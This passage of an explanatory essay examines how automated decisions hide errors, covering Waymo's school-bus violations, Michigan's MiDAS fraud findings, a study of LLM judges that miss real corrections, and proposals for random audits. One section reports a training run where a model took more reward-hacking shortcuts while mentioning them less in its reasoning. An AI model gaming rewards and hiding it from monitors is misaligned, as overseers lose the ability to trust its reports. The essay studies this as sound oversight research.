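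Waymo's own monitoring identified an incident on 22 September that turned out to be the first known case, and in October its engineers analysed a rise in such events. But a media report prompted the federal investigation, and Topka's question about a recall followed a letter based on footage from the district's cameras. Without people outside the company, the public might not have learned of the fault, and NHTSA would have had much less evidence to check whether Waymo had fixed it.

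### Whether the software changes worked

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that Waymo tested its software on the district's buses in December, but that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. One had a different cause from the fault in the recall. On 12 January an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding.

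*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus while students were boarding. The software had stopped the car and requested help, but the human assistant gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo could look for similar mistakes by comparing a random sample of assistants' answers with the cars' video.

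In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the fault. Most of the violations the agency had identified came after Waymo finished installing the software, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency referred to "a large number of reported incidents", but the total is hidden, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

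This finding shows that the changes did not end the violations, but it does not show how much the changes helped. Waymo's recall report mentions 12 citations before the fix was complete, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. If NHTSA's count includes those 12 and no other early cases, at least 13 violations came later. Thirteen violations over the following 50 weeks would be about one a month, more than 80% below the earlier rate of 1.5 a week. But if there were 75 later violations, the rate would not have fallen. A comparison would also need to account for school holidays, changes in fleet size and how often the cars met a stopped bus.

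*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, particularly if it holds in Austin, where cameras had caught the earlier violations. It is weaker evidence where buses have no cameras, because a citation requires someone to see or record the violation.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

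When Waymo announced the recall, it also said that it had "twelve times fewer injury crashes" involving pedestrians than human drivers, which would be a reduction of about 92%. *Waymo school buses probe*, from techyes, includes part of this claim. Waymo's software had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, which is enough to compare fairly common crashes but not deaths. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, over roughly three trillion miles of driving, so human drivers would be involved in only one or two deaths in 100 million miles.

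A fair comparison between driverless cars and human drivers has to use similar roads and times, because robotaxis operate in a few chosen cities. It also has to use the same definition of a crash. In Austin in 2024, the city recorded two crashes involving self-driving cars, while The Texas Tribune (2026) put the total in federal figures at "fewer than two dozen". Companies have to report minor collisions that human drivers often settle without the police, so comparing company reports with police records would make driverless cars look worse than they are. Researchers can adjust for unreported crashes by human drivers, but the result then depends on their estimate of how many there were.

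Waymo's safety advantage may well be real despite the failures in Austin. Waymo says that none of the violations in its recall report led to a collision, and that its cars could still detect and avoid a child while passing a bus. If one illegal pass in 10,000 ended in a collision, there would be no crash report for the other 9,999.

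## Michigan's automated findings of benefit fraud

Cameras on school buses filmed driverless cars breaking the law in Austin, but often only the claimant can tell that a decision about a benefit claim is wrong. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to make tens of thousands of fraud findings. Many of the accused learned of the findings only after the deadline to appeal, according to *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in one of the lawsuits that followed.

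MiDAS followed fixed if-then rules, known as logic trees, and did not depend on modern AI. A clerk with a printed copy of the rules could have reached the same results. Avola, the Dutch program for welfare decisions, also follows written rules, but it only makes recommendations. MiDAS could flag a case, find the claimant guilty and start collecting the money without a person making any of those decisions.

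The agency's staff had been reluctant to accuse people of fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. CSG Government Solutions, a contractor on the project, recommended automation partly to "reverse the Agency culture". The staff's reluctance may have let some dishonest claimants off. But an employee who declines to accuse someone is also overriding the system, and the agency could have checked whether the evidence in those cases was weak.

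### From a wage record to a penalty

Under Michigan law, an overpayment is fraud only if the claimant caused it by intentionally misstating or hiding important information. Khadija Cole's case shows how the agency got from a wage record to a finding of fraud.

MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer did not break the wages down by week, the software divided them equally among the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, then lost the job and honestly claimed benefits for the other eight, would appear to have earned $500 every week and hidden the last eight weeks of pay.

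Cole received benefits in the spring of 2014. The agency recorded that she had also earned exactly $733.45 every week from 5 April to 28 June, and she argues that this figure came from the averaging formula. On 12 February 2015 MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and sent her emails that told her to check the account but did not mention fraud. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they had chosen electronic mail and 14 if they used the post.

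Cole did not reply, and on 26 February the agency found that she had committed fraud. It demanded $4,706 for the overpayment and a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824. This was the standard penalty for overpayments of $500 or more, and unpaid debts grew by 1% a month. Cole testified that she first learned of the findings when a statement of debt came by post around the summer of 2016.

She may not have been innocent. Someone often logged in to her account during this period, and in 2017 she admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy. But the agency had treated her silence as proof of intent before she made that admission.

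Answering the questionnaire could also lead to a finding of fraud. It asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers to the second question. MiDAS found intentional fraud whenever someone chose "I needed the money", even if that person had denied giving false information. It also found intentional fraud if the claimant answered that someone else had filed the claim or reported for them.

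### Notices, phone calls and appeals

A claimant had 30 days to ask the agency to reconsider, and could then appeal to an administrative law judge and eventually to the courts. This process could correct a wrong finding, but only if the claimant knew about the accusation.

MiDAS searched up to six years of old claims, so many of its questionnaires went to people who no longer received benefits and had little reason to check their accounts. Teddy Broe collected benefits in 2013. The agency ruled against him in July 2014 and sent its messages to an online account he had stopped using, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). He appealed in April 2015. The agency took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected his appeal as late, but it decided in his favour in November and later returned the money.

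Paper mail was unreliable too. When the post office returned letters as undeliverable, the agency kept sending more to the same address. In October 2014 it mailed a questionnaire to Michelle Davison at an address where she probably no longer lived. She phoned on 29 December and gave the address of a homeless shelter. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and 17 days after her call it issued a fraud finding. An examiner swore that he had decided the case himself and that his manager had approved it, so staff failed as well as software. Davison won a late appeal in 2017.

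People who opened their notices could still struggle to understand them. The agency sent two notices with the same title and form number, often under different case numbers. The first explained the overpayment, and the second accused the claimant of fraud without explaining why the agency thought the claimant had acted intentionally. In an April 2016 audit, the state auditor placed the agency's failure to give claimants facts and reasons in the audit's most serious category.

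Some claimants could have done more. Someone checked Patti Jo Cahoo's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she admitted regularly deleting the agency's emails. A subject line mentioning suspected fraud would have given her a better reason to open them.

Claimants who phoned for an explanation rarely got through. In two separate weeks of 2014, the agency left 89% of 263,726 calls unanswered, according to the auditor's figures in Michigan Building Trades' *News Briefs*. The share of people who never reached anyone was probably lower than 89%, because someone who got through on the tenth try would have added nine unanswered calls to the total.

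Staff in the collections unit took calls about debts. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, they told callers who asked about the fraud finding or an appeal to hang up and ring customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers. The head of the unit had no power to stop collection, even if a caller convinced her.

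In a 2020 follow-up, the auditor found that the agency still had no data on what had happened to 79% of the calls examined from 2018 and 2019, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020).

In December 2014 the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who protested on time. The agency forwarded his protest for a hearing, but the hearing office sent it back. In June 2015, with the matter still unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. It finally examined what he had submitted and declared its own findings "null and void" on 30 September, almost ten months after making them. The backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to the auditor's February 2016 report as described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

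### How few errors the appeals caught

The same audit found that judges upheld the agency in only 8% of fraud appeals. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) described this as a 92% error rate. That figure is closer to an overturn rate, and it covers only people who appealed. Some of them also won with little opposition from the agency. WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* reported that Carolyn Hayes, a claimant from Ypsilanti, said nobody from the agency came to her hearing. The agency also won only 21% of appeals that did not concern fraud.

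A better estimate comes from the agency's own review of findings that nobody had appealed, reported in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, while 62,784 penalties had gone unappealed. Reviewers reversed 43,928 of those, or 70%, according to MIRS News Service. Even if claimants had won all 4,955 appeals, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrongful findings.

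### What the 93% figure measures

The best-known error rate comes from an earlier, partial review that the agency finished in December 2016. The agency examined 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and reversed 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The full review in August 2017 also covered cases in which staff had taken part.

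| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Resolved by computer, full review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, full review | 22,589 | 44% |

The 40,195 cases probably include the first 22,427. If so, reviewers reversed about 74% of the remaining computer decisions. The number of automated cases also depends on the definition. The agency estimated that only 14.8% of all its findings might count as "auto-adjudication" as the people suing it used the term, but in its own review it classed well over half as resolved by computer.

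A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. Reviewers reversed every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire, because failing to answer is not evidence of intent to defraud. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had been overpaid but had not meant to commit fraud. In others, it had assigned wages to weeks when the person had not worked. The agency had an interest in stressing honest overpayments, since they make its software look less wrong. But the distinction mattered to claimants, because a finding of fraud raised the debt on a $1,000 overpayment from $1,000 to $5,000 plus interest.

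In the table, the error rate for cases that involved an investigator is about half the rate for automated cases. Investigators may have prevented some errors, because they could notice a wage record that made no sense. But the two groups of cases may also have differed from the start. If claimants who replied to the questionnaire were more likely to have their cases referred to an investigator, the automated group would contain more cases with unanswered questionnaires, and the reviewers reversed the findings in all of those.

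Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers reverse every finding based on silence and 30% of the others, whether or not staff took part.

| Per 1,000 findings | Resolved by computer | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| No reply from the claimant | 790, all reversed | 200, all reversed |
| Other findings | 210, of which 63 reversed | 800, of which 240 reversed |
| Total reversed | 853 (85%) | 440 (44%) |

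The totals match the agency's real percentages, although the investigators in this example are no more accurate than the computer. The agency could have tested the effect of human involvement by randomly assigning similar flagged cases to the computer or to investigators.

The records also make it hard to tell how much work staff did. Employees could use the same logic trees as the software, and some of their work was entering a reply or clicking to record that none had come. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee opened the investigation, and an automated batch process closed it about four hours later. Another employee nevertheless swore that she had decided the case.

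Whatever the reason for the gap, a 44% reversal rate is very bad, because it means about 9,900 findings were wrong even though an investigator had been involved. Bringing staff back would not have been enough if they had kept using the same questionnaires and rules. After August 2015, the agency required trained staff to investigate and decide every fraud case, and to contact the claimant or employer if they needed more information.

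### Nearly four years to a full count

People inside the agency doubted the automated fraud findings long before the public did. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against using logic trees for fraud findings and that his advice "went unheeded". The court could not establish when he gave this advice or to which director.

The contractor, CSG, also reported in May 2014 that documents supporting older cases were often no longer available, according to records that journalists obtained and Government Technology described. The records show that a judge had blamed a MiDAS "glitch" that April, six months after the launch. A judge can correct one claimant's case but has no control over the software that produced it.

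Lawyers who represented many claimants could more easily see a pattern. Steve Gray, director of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Project, told Michigan Public (2015) that fraud cases had jumped around the time the new system arrived. One claimant in the same report paid a lawyer $2,000 that he had saved for his taxes, and won. Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home* reports that another claimant, David Vela, learned of the accusation against him when the state garnished his wages, and that a University of Michigan legal clinic helped him.

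In April 2015 several claimants and the Sugar Law Center, a Detroit legal organisation, sued state officials in a case called *Zynda*. The local television station FOX 17 ran a series of reports on false accusations. In August the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, switched off automated fraud findings. She testified that staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. The timing suggests that outside pressure also influenced her decision, but her account shows that employees could still report problems.

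The change protected new claimants but did not help people the agency had already accused. In November 2015 the US Department of Labor concluded that the agency had broken federal law by finding intentional fraud without having staff assess intent, and by relying on estimated wages. Federal officials pressed Michigan to reopen old cases, and Congressman Sander Levin warned that the state could lose $100 million in federal funding. An agency spokesman replied that state law barred the agency from re-examining cases more than a year old.

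The growth of a state fund that received the penalties had been a clue to the errors. The fund rose from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). But officials could take this growth as evidence that the software was catching fraud that staff had missed, which was one reason for buying it. Telling success from error would have required checking individual cases. Journalists who tried to investigate faced high costs. Gongwer, a political news service, received fee estimates of many thousands of dollars for internal communications.

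Michigan agreed to a wider review when it settled *Zynda* in February 2017. The state finished the review in August, 46 months after MiDAS began making fraud findings and two years after the agency stopped the automated findings. WKAR (2017) reported that by then the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people and was refunding $20.8 million.

### The Bauserman settlement

Refunds did not cover other losses, such as legal fees or the effects of a bankruptcy. Bauserman sued the agency in September 2015 on behalf of himself and others, three weeks before it withdrew its findings against him. In 2017 an appeals court dismissed the case on the grounds that he had filed too late. The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed in 2019, ruling that the six-month limit began when the state took a claimant's property. If the limit had begun with the notice, people who never saw it could have lost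 their right to sue before they knew they had that right.

In July 2022 the same court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to a fair process. Two of the dissenting judges argued that only the legislature could create a right to such damages. The third objected that the majority had replaced an existing legal test without being asked to, and would have refused damages under the old one. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether the claimants' allegations were true. The state then settled for $20 million. In July 2024 it was still asking claimants to return signed releases by 19 August, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release* (2024).

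Claimants had less success against individual officials. In June 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that Moffet-Massey and Geskey were immune from the remaining claims in Cahoo's lawsuit. In the ruling, published as FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the judges stressed that the agency had sent these claimants notices and offered several levels of appeal before it took any money. They held that no earlier case had clearly established that such notices broke the law, without deciding whether the notices were adequate.

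## What is lost when AI also does the checking

After MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment agency had trained staff investigate every fraud case, which is slow and expensive. Today it could instead have a second AI system read each case and flag suspicious patterns, such as the same wage in every week. This would also cover findings that appeals miss because the people accused never opened their notices.

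AI researchers already use LLM judges, which are large language models that grade another system's output. An LLM judge costs little, and it could replace the people who used to notice errors if it detected the same ones.

### Planted mistakes and real complaints

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared the errors AI models could fix on their own with those they could fix after a user complained.

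They began with errors they had planted, so that they knew the right answer. They took 500 hard questions, mostly about code and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made four copies of each answer, each with a different kind of error. In the first it swapped a cause with its effect. In the second it deleted a crucial detail, so that, for example, a command to delete inactive users' accounts would delete everyone's. In the third it replaced a name or number with a plausible wrong one, and in the fourth it reversed a piece of logic, such as by changing "true" to "false". Gemini 3 Flash also wrote short, casual complaints about each mistake, like those a user might type on a phone.

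Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, then each revised every spoiled answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was given the correct fix and checked whether each revision had made it.

For the other half of the experiment, the researchers used 1,000 examples from a public collection of people's chats with AI models. They kept only complaints that would apply to anyone who asked the same question. If a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, for example, they excluded that complaint.

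| Problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 49% | 81% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The larger model fixed most problems with no complaint to guide it, so a company could correct many errors before any customer reported them. But in real conversations, it failed to fix 30% of problems without feedback, compared with 11% when it had feedback.

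Even vague complaints helped the models fix planted errors. When the complaint identified the problem but not the solution, the larger model fixed about 6 percentage points more errors than with no feedback, and the smaller model about 17 points more. When told only "wrong", they fixed about 3 and 10 points more, respectively. That feedback could also mislead the larger model, which did slightly worse after it when the mistake was a swapped cause and effect.

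### What the judge preferred

A company that wants to know whether complaints improve its chatbot might ask an LLM judge to compare answers written with and without them. The researchers did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, giving it the conversation and both revisions but not the complaint. For the larger model's revisions in real conversations, it preferred the version written without the complaint 55% of the time and the version written with it 33%, and called the rest ties.

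A company that trusted this result would conclude that complaints made its answers worse, and might stop collecting them. Liu and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion in 2025, when they used a different automated grader and found that answers rewritten from scratch beat answers rewritten with users' feedback.

When both revisions fix the error, the judge may be right to prefer the one written without feedback, because it may be better in other respects. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore picked out the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, since a reliable judge should always prefer that revision.

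| Only the revision with feedback fixed the problem | Cases | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 205 | 55% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 574 | 81% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 215 | 34% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 274 | 54% |

In the third row, the judge did worse than a coin toss.

The same judge could recognise planted errors in an easier test, where it compared o3's original answer with the spoiled copy, which was identical apart from the mistake. It chose the original 97% to 99% of the time. Revisions differ in many ways at once, and the ones written without feedback made more changes to style and fewer to content. The researchers think the judge rewarded the changes to style. A company that tested its checker only on pairs that differ by a single mistake would greatly overestimate how many errors it catches in ordinary use.

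### Correlated failure

Two checkers are most useful if they miss different errors. If each catches 70% of 1,000 errors and their misses are unrelated, about 90 errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 300 get past both and the second checker catches nothing new. Its agreement with the first may also make people more confident in the wrong answers.

Systems have correlated failures when they tend to miss the same cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that a model would be bad at judging errors it could not fix itself. To test this, they took cases where the smaller model had corrected a planted error with feedback but not without it, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to judge the two revisions. Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct revision 88% of the time when it had fixed the same error without feedback, and 72% of the time when it had needed feedback.

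The smaller model's results fit this pattern. When it judged its own revisions, it chose correctly in 68% of cases, compared with 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Errors that the smaller model missed were often easy for the stronger one to detect.

A strong model can be a useful check on a weaker one. But a company will often want its strongest model to do the work, which leaves nothing stronger to check it. Better models will make fewer errors and catch more of them, but the remaining errors will tend to be hard for the first model to avoid and for the checking model to catch.

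Shared errors can also inflate published accuracy figures. Meta claims 13% fewer mistakes, but if it used another model to decide the right answers in the tests behind that claim, any mistake both models made would have counted as correct.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

The figures for real conversations are much less certain than those for planted errors. There was no independent right answer for the real complaints, so the AI checker assessed whether each revision did what the user had asked. That test favors revisions written with access to the complaint, and users are sometimes wrong.

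The researchers compared the checker's verdicts with human labels using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations, so some of the 215 cases in which only feedback supposedly fixed the problem must be mislabelled.

As a rough calculation, suppose the judge preferred the revision with feedback in 80% of the correctly labelled cases and 20% of the mislabelled ones. It would then score 34% if about three-quarters of the labels were wrong. That would be a lot of bad labels, but agreement this weak doesn't rule it out. The 55% for planted errors is stronger evidence that the judge missed many real corrections.

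The planted errors have their own weakness, because a model that knew the mistake wrote the complaints. Gemini models also did most of the error-planting, revising and judging. Models from different companies might share fewer blind spots, although an early test with an OpenAI model as the reviser gave similar results.

The experiment also does not establish that human reviewers would have judged better. In a small test, the researchers found that people struggled to compare the revisions because the answers were long and many required specialist knowledge. Users who have run the code or know the town an answer describes may catch errors that a hired reviewer would miss. Replacing a hired reviewer with an LLM judge may therefore lose little, but removing users' means of complaining loses information that neither reviewer has.

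### Fewer mentions and more shortcuts

Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. A developer might be tempted to penalise reasoning that mentions shortcuts.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from Google's products, that put this kind of pressure on the written reasoning. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but solutions with the features of a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

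For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took about 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. Someone counting only mentions would have thought the model was improving, but Google could tell it wasn't because it also examined the solutions.

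This was a single small run, and it involved a model's reasoning rather than customers' complaints. But it is an unusually clear case of reports falling while faults increased, because Google measured both.

### Institutions that depend on people

An organisation can make the same mistake as that training run if it rewards managers for receiving few complaints. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) predicts that powerful AI will make such mistakes much more serious. It describes a society that hands more and more decisions to systems trained on easily measured goals. Companies pursue profit as a proxy for value to customers, and police forces try to reduce complaints as a proxy for keeping people safe. At first the measure and the real aim improve together, but as the systems get more capable, they find ways to improve the measure that don't serve the aim.

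Organisations gamed targets long before AI. The online essay *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* restates Christiano's claim as one of degree, that machine learning widens the existing gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals. It questions whether this outcome is likely enough to worry about, but does not call its objections decisive.

Better measurement would solve part of the problem, but an organisation must also have a reason to act on what it learns. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Humans influence institutions explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because companies and governments cannot function without people willing to do the work. As AI takes over that work, the implicit influence weakens, and explicit influence may weaken with it.

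The Michigan staff who were reluctant to accuse people of fraud had a little implicit influence, because while the agency relied on them, it had to persuade them, replace them or accept fewer accusations. Software applied the rules to everyone without that negotiation. An LLM judge would not have restored that influence, because an agency can ignore its warnings or switch it off without losing any staff.

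Employees can use the freedom that lets them resist a bad policy to obstruct a fair one or favour their friends, and many institutions have treated people badly even when fully staffed by humans. Automation can remove those abuses as well as useful resistance.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from single institutions to the economy, culture and the state. They expect that as people lose influence over one of these, they will lose it faster over the others. For instance, a company with more economic power can shape public opinion and then the law. They call this process gradual disempowerment and argue that it could permanently remove people's influence over the systems they depend on, even if no AI system seizes power. They regard that outcome as an existential catastrophe. Their forecast is about the whole of society, so a benefits agency that ignored its claimants for two years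 is weak evidence for it.

### Customers, voters and courts

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, finds the argument clever but unconvincing. It points out that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, with or without AI, and that people are mostly safe because society does not unite in this way. The post expects AI to be similarly divided among many owners and countries, and considers lasting checks and balances much more likely than AI systems colluding against humans.

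Even without colluding, ten banks could each close their phone lines to save money, leaving an unhappy customer with no better bank to join. Competition would still help if one bank kept its phone staff and customers noticed the difference. But it does little for people who cannot judge the service until something goes wrong, and nothing for benefit claimants, who cannot switch to another provider.

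Another critique, the Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, argues that people will keep much of their formal power. Even if nobody earns wages, some people will own the companies and machines, and governments can tax what AI earns. People will also decide which films and news to pay for, and politicians will still hold office. It concludes that the plausible dangers are AI systems that do not do what people want, or a small group of people holding most of the power. It guesses that a future in which AI does what people want but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either.

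This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity will lose control, but it is less reassuring to someone whose complaint has gone unanswered. If a handful of officials and executives keep their power, they may have no more need to listen to that person than a machine would.

Voters and courts can still force organisations to listen. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay Moffatt, a Brazilian court got Meta to promise human checks, and Spanish legislators gave customers a right to reach a person. But somebody had to bring each dispute to court, often with evidence that the organisation would not have collected. In Michigan, the remedy took years.

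Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises forecasts of gradual decline for leaving out resistance. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. He expects AI to provoke organised opposition and social conflict, which could halt or reverse its spread. Commonwealth Bank's staff and their union organised such opposition on a small scale when they fought the bank's job cuts, but this gets harder as fewer staff remain.

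Jedlička also stresses that people respond more to what they believe about AI than to its measurable effects. If so, the public might fight a system that makes fewer errors than the staff it replaced and tolerate one that makes more. Public opposition corrects errors better when people can find out whether a system makes more or fewer of them than the staff did.

The same difficulty weakens another reply in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, that society can deal with slow problems as they emerge. People have more time to respond to a gradual loss than to a sudden one, but the extra time helps only if they notice the loss, and they can easily mistake a slow fall in complaints for good news.

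### AI on the complainant's side

AI could also help people complain. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests that many problems of political oversight could be solved if everyone had an AI system representing their interests. Such a system could also help someone dispute a bill. An assistant with access to Teddy Broe's old online account could have found Michigan's questionnaire, warned him of the deadline and drafted a reply. It could have compared Khadija Cole's payslips with the agency's averaged wages in seconds. Cheap help like this could lead to many more complaints about small losses.

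More complaints lead to more corrections only if the organisation can handle them. In the earlier example of a million automated decisions, the organisation received 200 genuine complaints and 990 mistaken ones. Suppose AI assistants make both five times as common, giving the organisation 1,000 genuine complaints and 4,950 mistaken ones. If staff have time to read only 1,190, chosen at random, they will still find about 200 genuine ones. To benefit, the organisation would need either more reviewers or software that can pick out the complaints likely to be genuine.

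Software is good at grouping similar complaints, and a thousand reports of the same fault are easier to spot than 200. Letting software dismiss complaints is riskier. An LLM judge that cannot detect an error unaided may also miss it when someone points it out, particularly if the other side's answer is better written. If the claimant's assistant and the agency's checker run on the same model, both may miss a faulty rule.

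The claimant can make up for some of this by supplying evidence that neither system has, such as a payslip, a screenshot or a photograph of the leaking seal. This works only if the assistant asks for the evidence and the organisation's form accepts attachments.

People would also need an assistant that acts in their interest. Meta's support assistant explains how to appeal against Meta's decisions, and Meta decides what the assistant is for. An independent assistant would avoid that conflict of interest, but *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* describes a possible future in which many people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down bad news. A customer with an assistant like that might never learn that there was anything to complain about.

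## Ways to keep errors visible after people leave

An AI assistant can dispute only errors that it or its user has noticed, so an organisation that automates still has to search for its own mistakes. It should start before its staff leave, because afterwards nobody can explain which errors they used to catch.

### Before the staff leave

The organisation first lists the error signals from each step where a person handles the case and can notice a problem. In a billing department, an agent might correct old addresses, waive fees on bills that arrived late and message another team about double charges. The list records what the agent sees, what they do about it and who else hears of it. Managers can then decide which signals to replace and which to give up.

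Written procedures leave out many of these habits, so someone has to watch people work and ask about the exceptions. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may not want to help, or may exaggerate how much they catch. Outsiders can help too. De Troya and colleagues mapped the Dutch welfare program with city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups, who helped identify hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not show, including people's inability to contest a wrong decision.

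An organisation can test the list by running the old and new processes side by side. Staff decide each case as usual, the software decides the same cases without its decisions being acted on, and neither has access to the other's answers. Suppose they disagree on 500 of 10,000 cases. Experienced reviewers, who don't know which answer came from the software, find that the staff were right in 200 and the software in 300. The software did better, but the 200 cases are examples of correct decisions the organisation will lose when the software replaces the staff.

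The disagreements don't include cases where staff and the software made the same mistake. If reviewers also check a random 500 of the 9,500 agreements and find 5 wrong, there are probably about 95 shared mistakes. Adding these to the mistakes found in the disagreements gives about 395 for staff and 295 for the software. A manager who treated the staff's decisions as correct would have counted all 500 disagreements as software mistakes. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, a design for recording human approvals of AI work, also caution that disagreement with a recorded decision does not measure correctness.

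Running both processes side by side means paying for both, and rare faults may not occur during a month-long trial. It also can't show how customers will react to the software, because they are still dealing with staff. The organisation needs a staged rollout to learn that. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) includes staged rollout in a framework for automating work on invoices and bank statements. Before moving all its customers, a company can start with 5% and check whether more of them give up.

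### Cases that stay with people

After launch, the organisation can keep sending a random share of cases, such as 1%, to people. A person who handles a case from the start can phone the customer and learn things that are missing from the file. People will also approve some applicants the software would have refused, so the organisation finds out how those applicants turn out.

Sending staff a random share of cases, including plenty of normal ones, also keeps them in practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers of industrial plants automated the routine work and left operators to take over when something went wrong. Without the routine work, operators lost the skill they needed in an emergency. A company that sends its staff only the strangest cases has the same problem, because new employees never learn what a normal case looks like.

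When a lottery sends a share of claims to human reviewers, two people with identical claims may get different decisions because only one of them was reviewed by a person. Two clerks can also disagree about identical claims, but the possibility is a good reason to give both claimants the same right of appeal. The share reviewed by people is also an easy target for budget cuts, since software appears able to do the work more cheaply.

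If people review only the cases that software flags because that looks more efficient, nobody sees the errors it misses. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of food benefits in the United States. Reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target when the AI flagged every error the study assumed it could detect. Adding ordinary reviews of unflagged cases brought 25 to the target, even when the AI flagged only 60% of those errors.

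In the same simulation, flagged cases got no ordinary review afterwards, so any error the first reviewer did not correct stayed in place. The exact numbers depend on the study's assumptions, and no real caseworkers took part.

### Auditing at random

A random audit lets an organisation estimate how many errors it makes, which it cannot do from complaints. Suppose an organisation makes 1,000,000 decisions a month. Careful reviewers check 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find 60 errors, or 2%. For a share *p* in a sample of *n*, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 0.5 percentage points here. The organisation therefore makes about 20,000 errors a month, probably between 15,000 and 25,000.

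The margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of decisions, so 3,000 cases would give almost the same margin for ten million decisions. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases.

| Errors found in 3,000 cases | Estimated error rate | Plausible errors per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 15,000 to 25,000 |
| 6 | 0.2% | about 700 to 4,400 |
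| 0 | 0% | 0 to about 1,000 |

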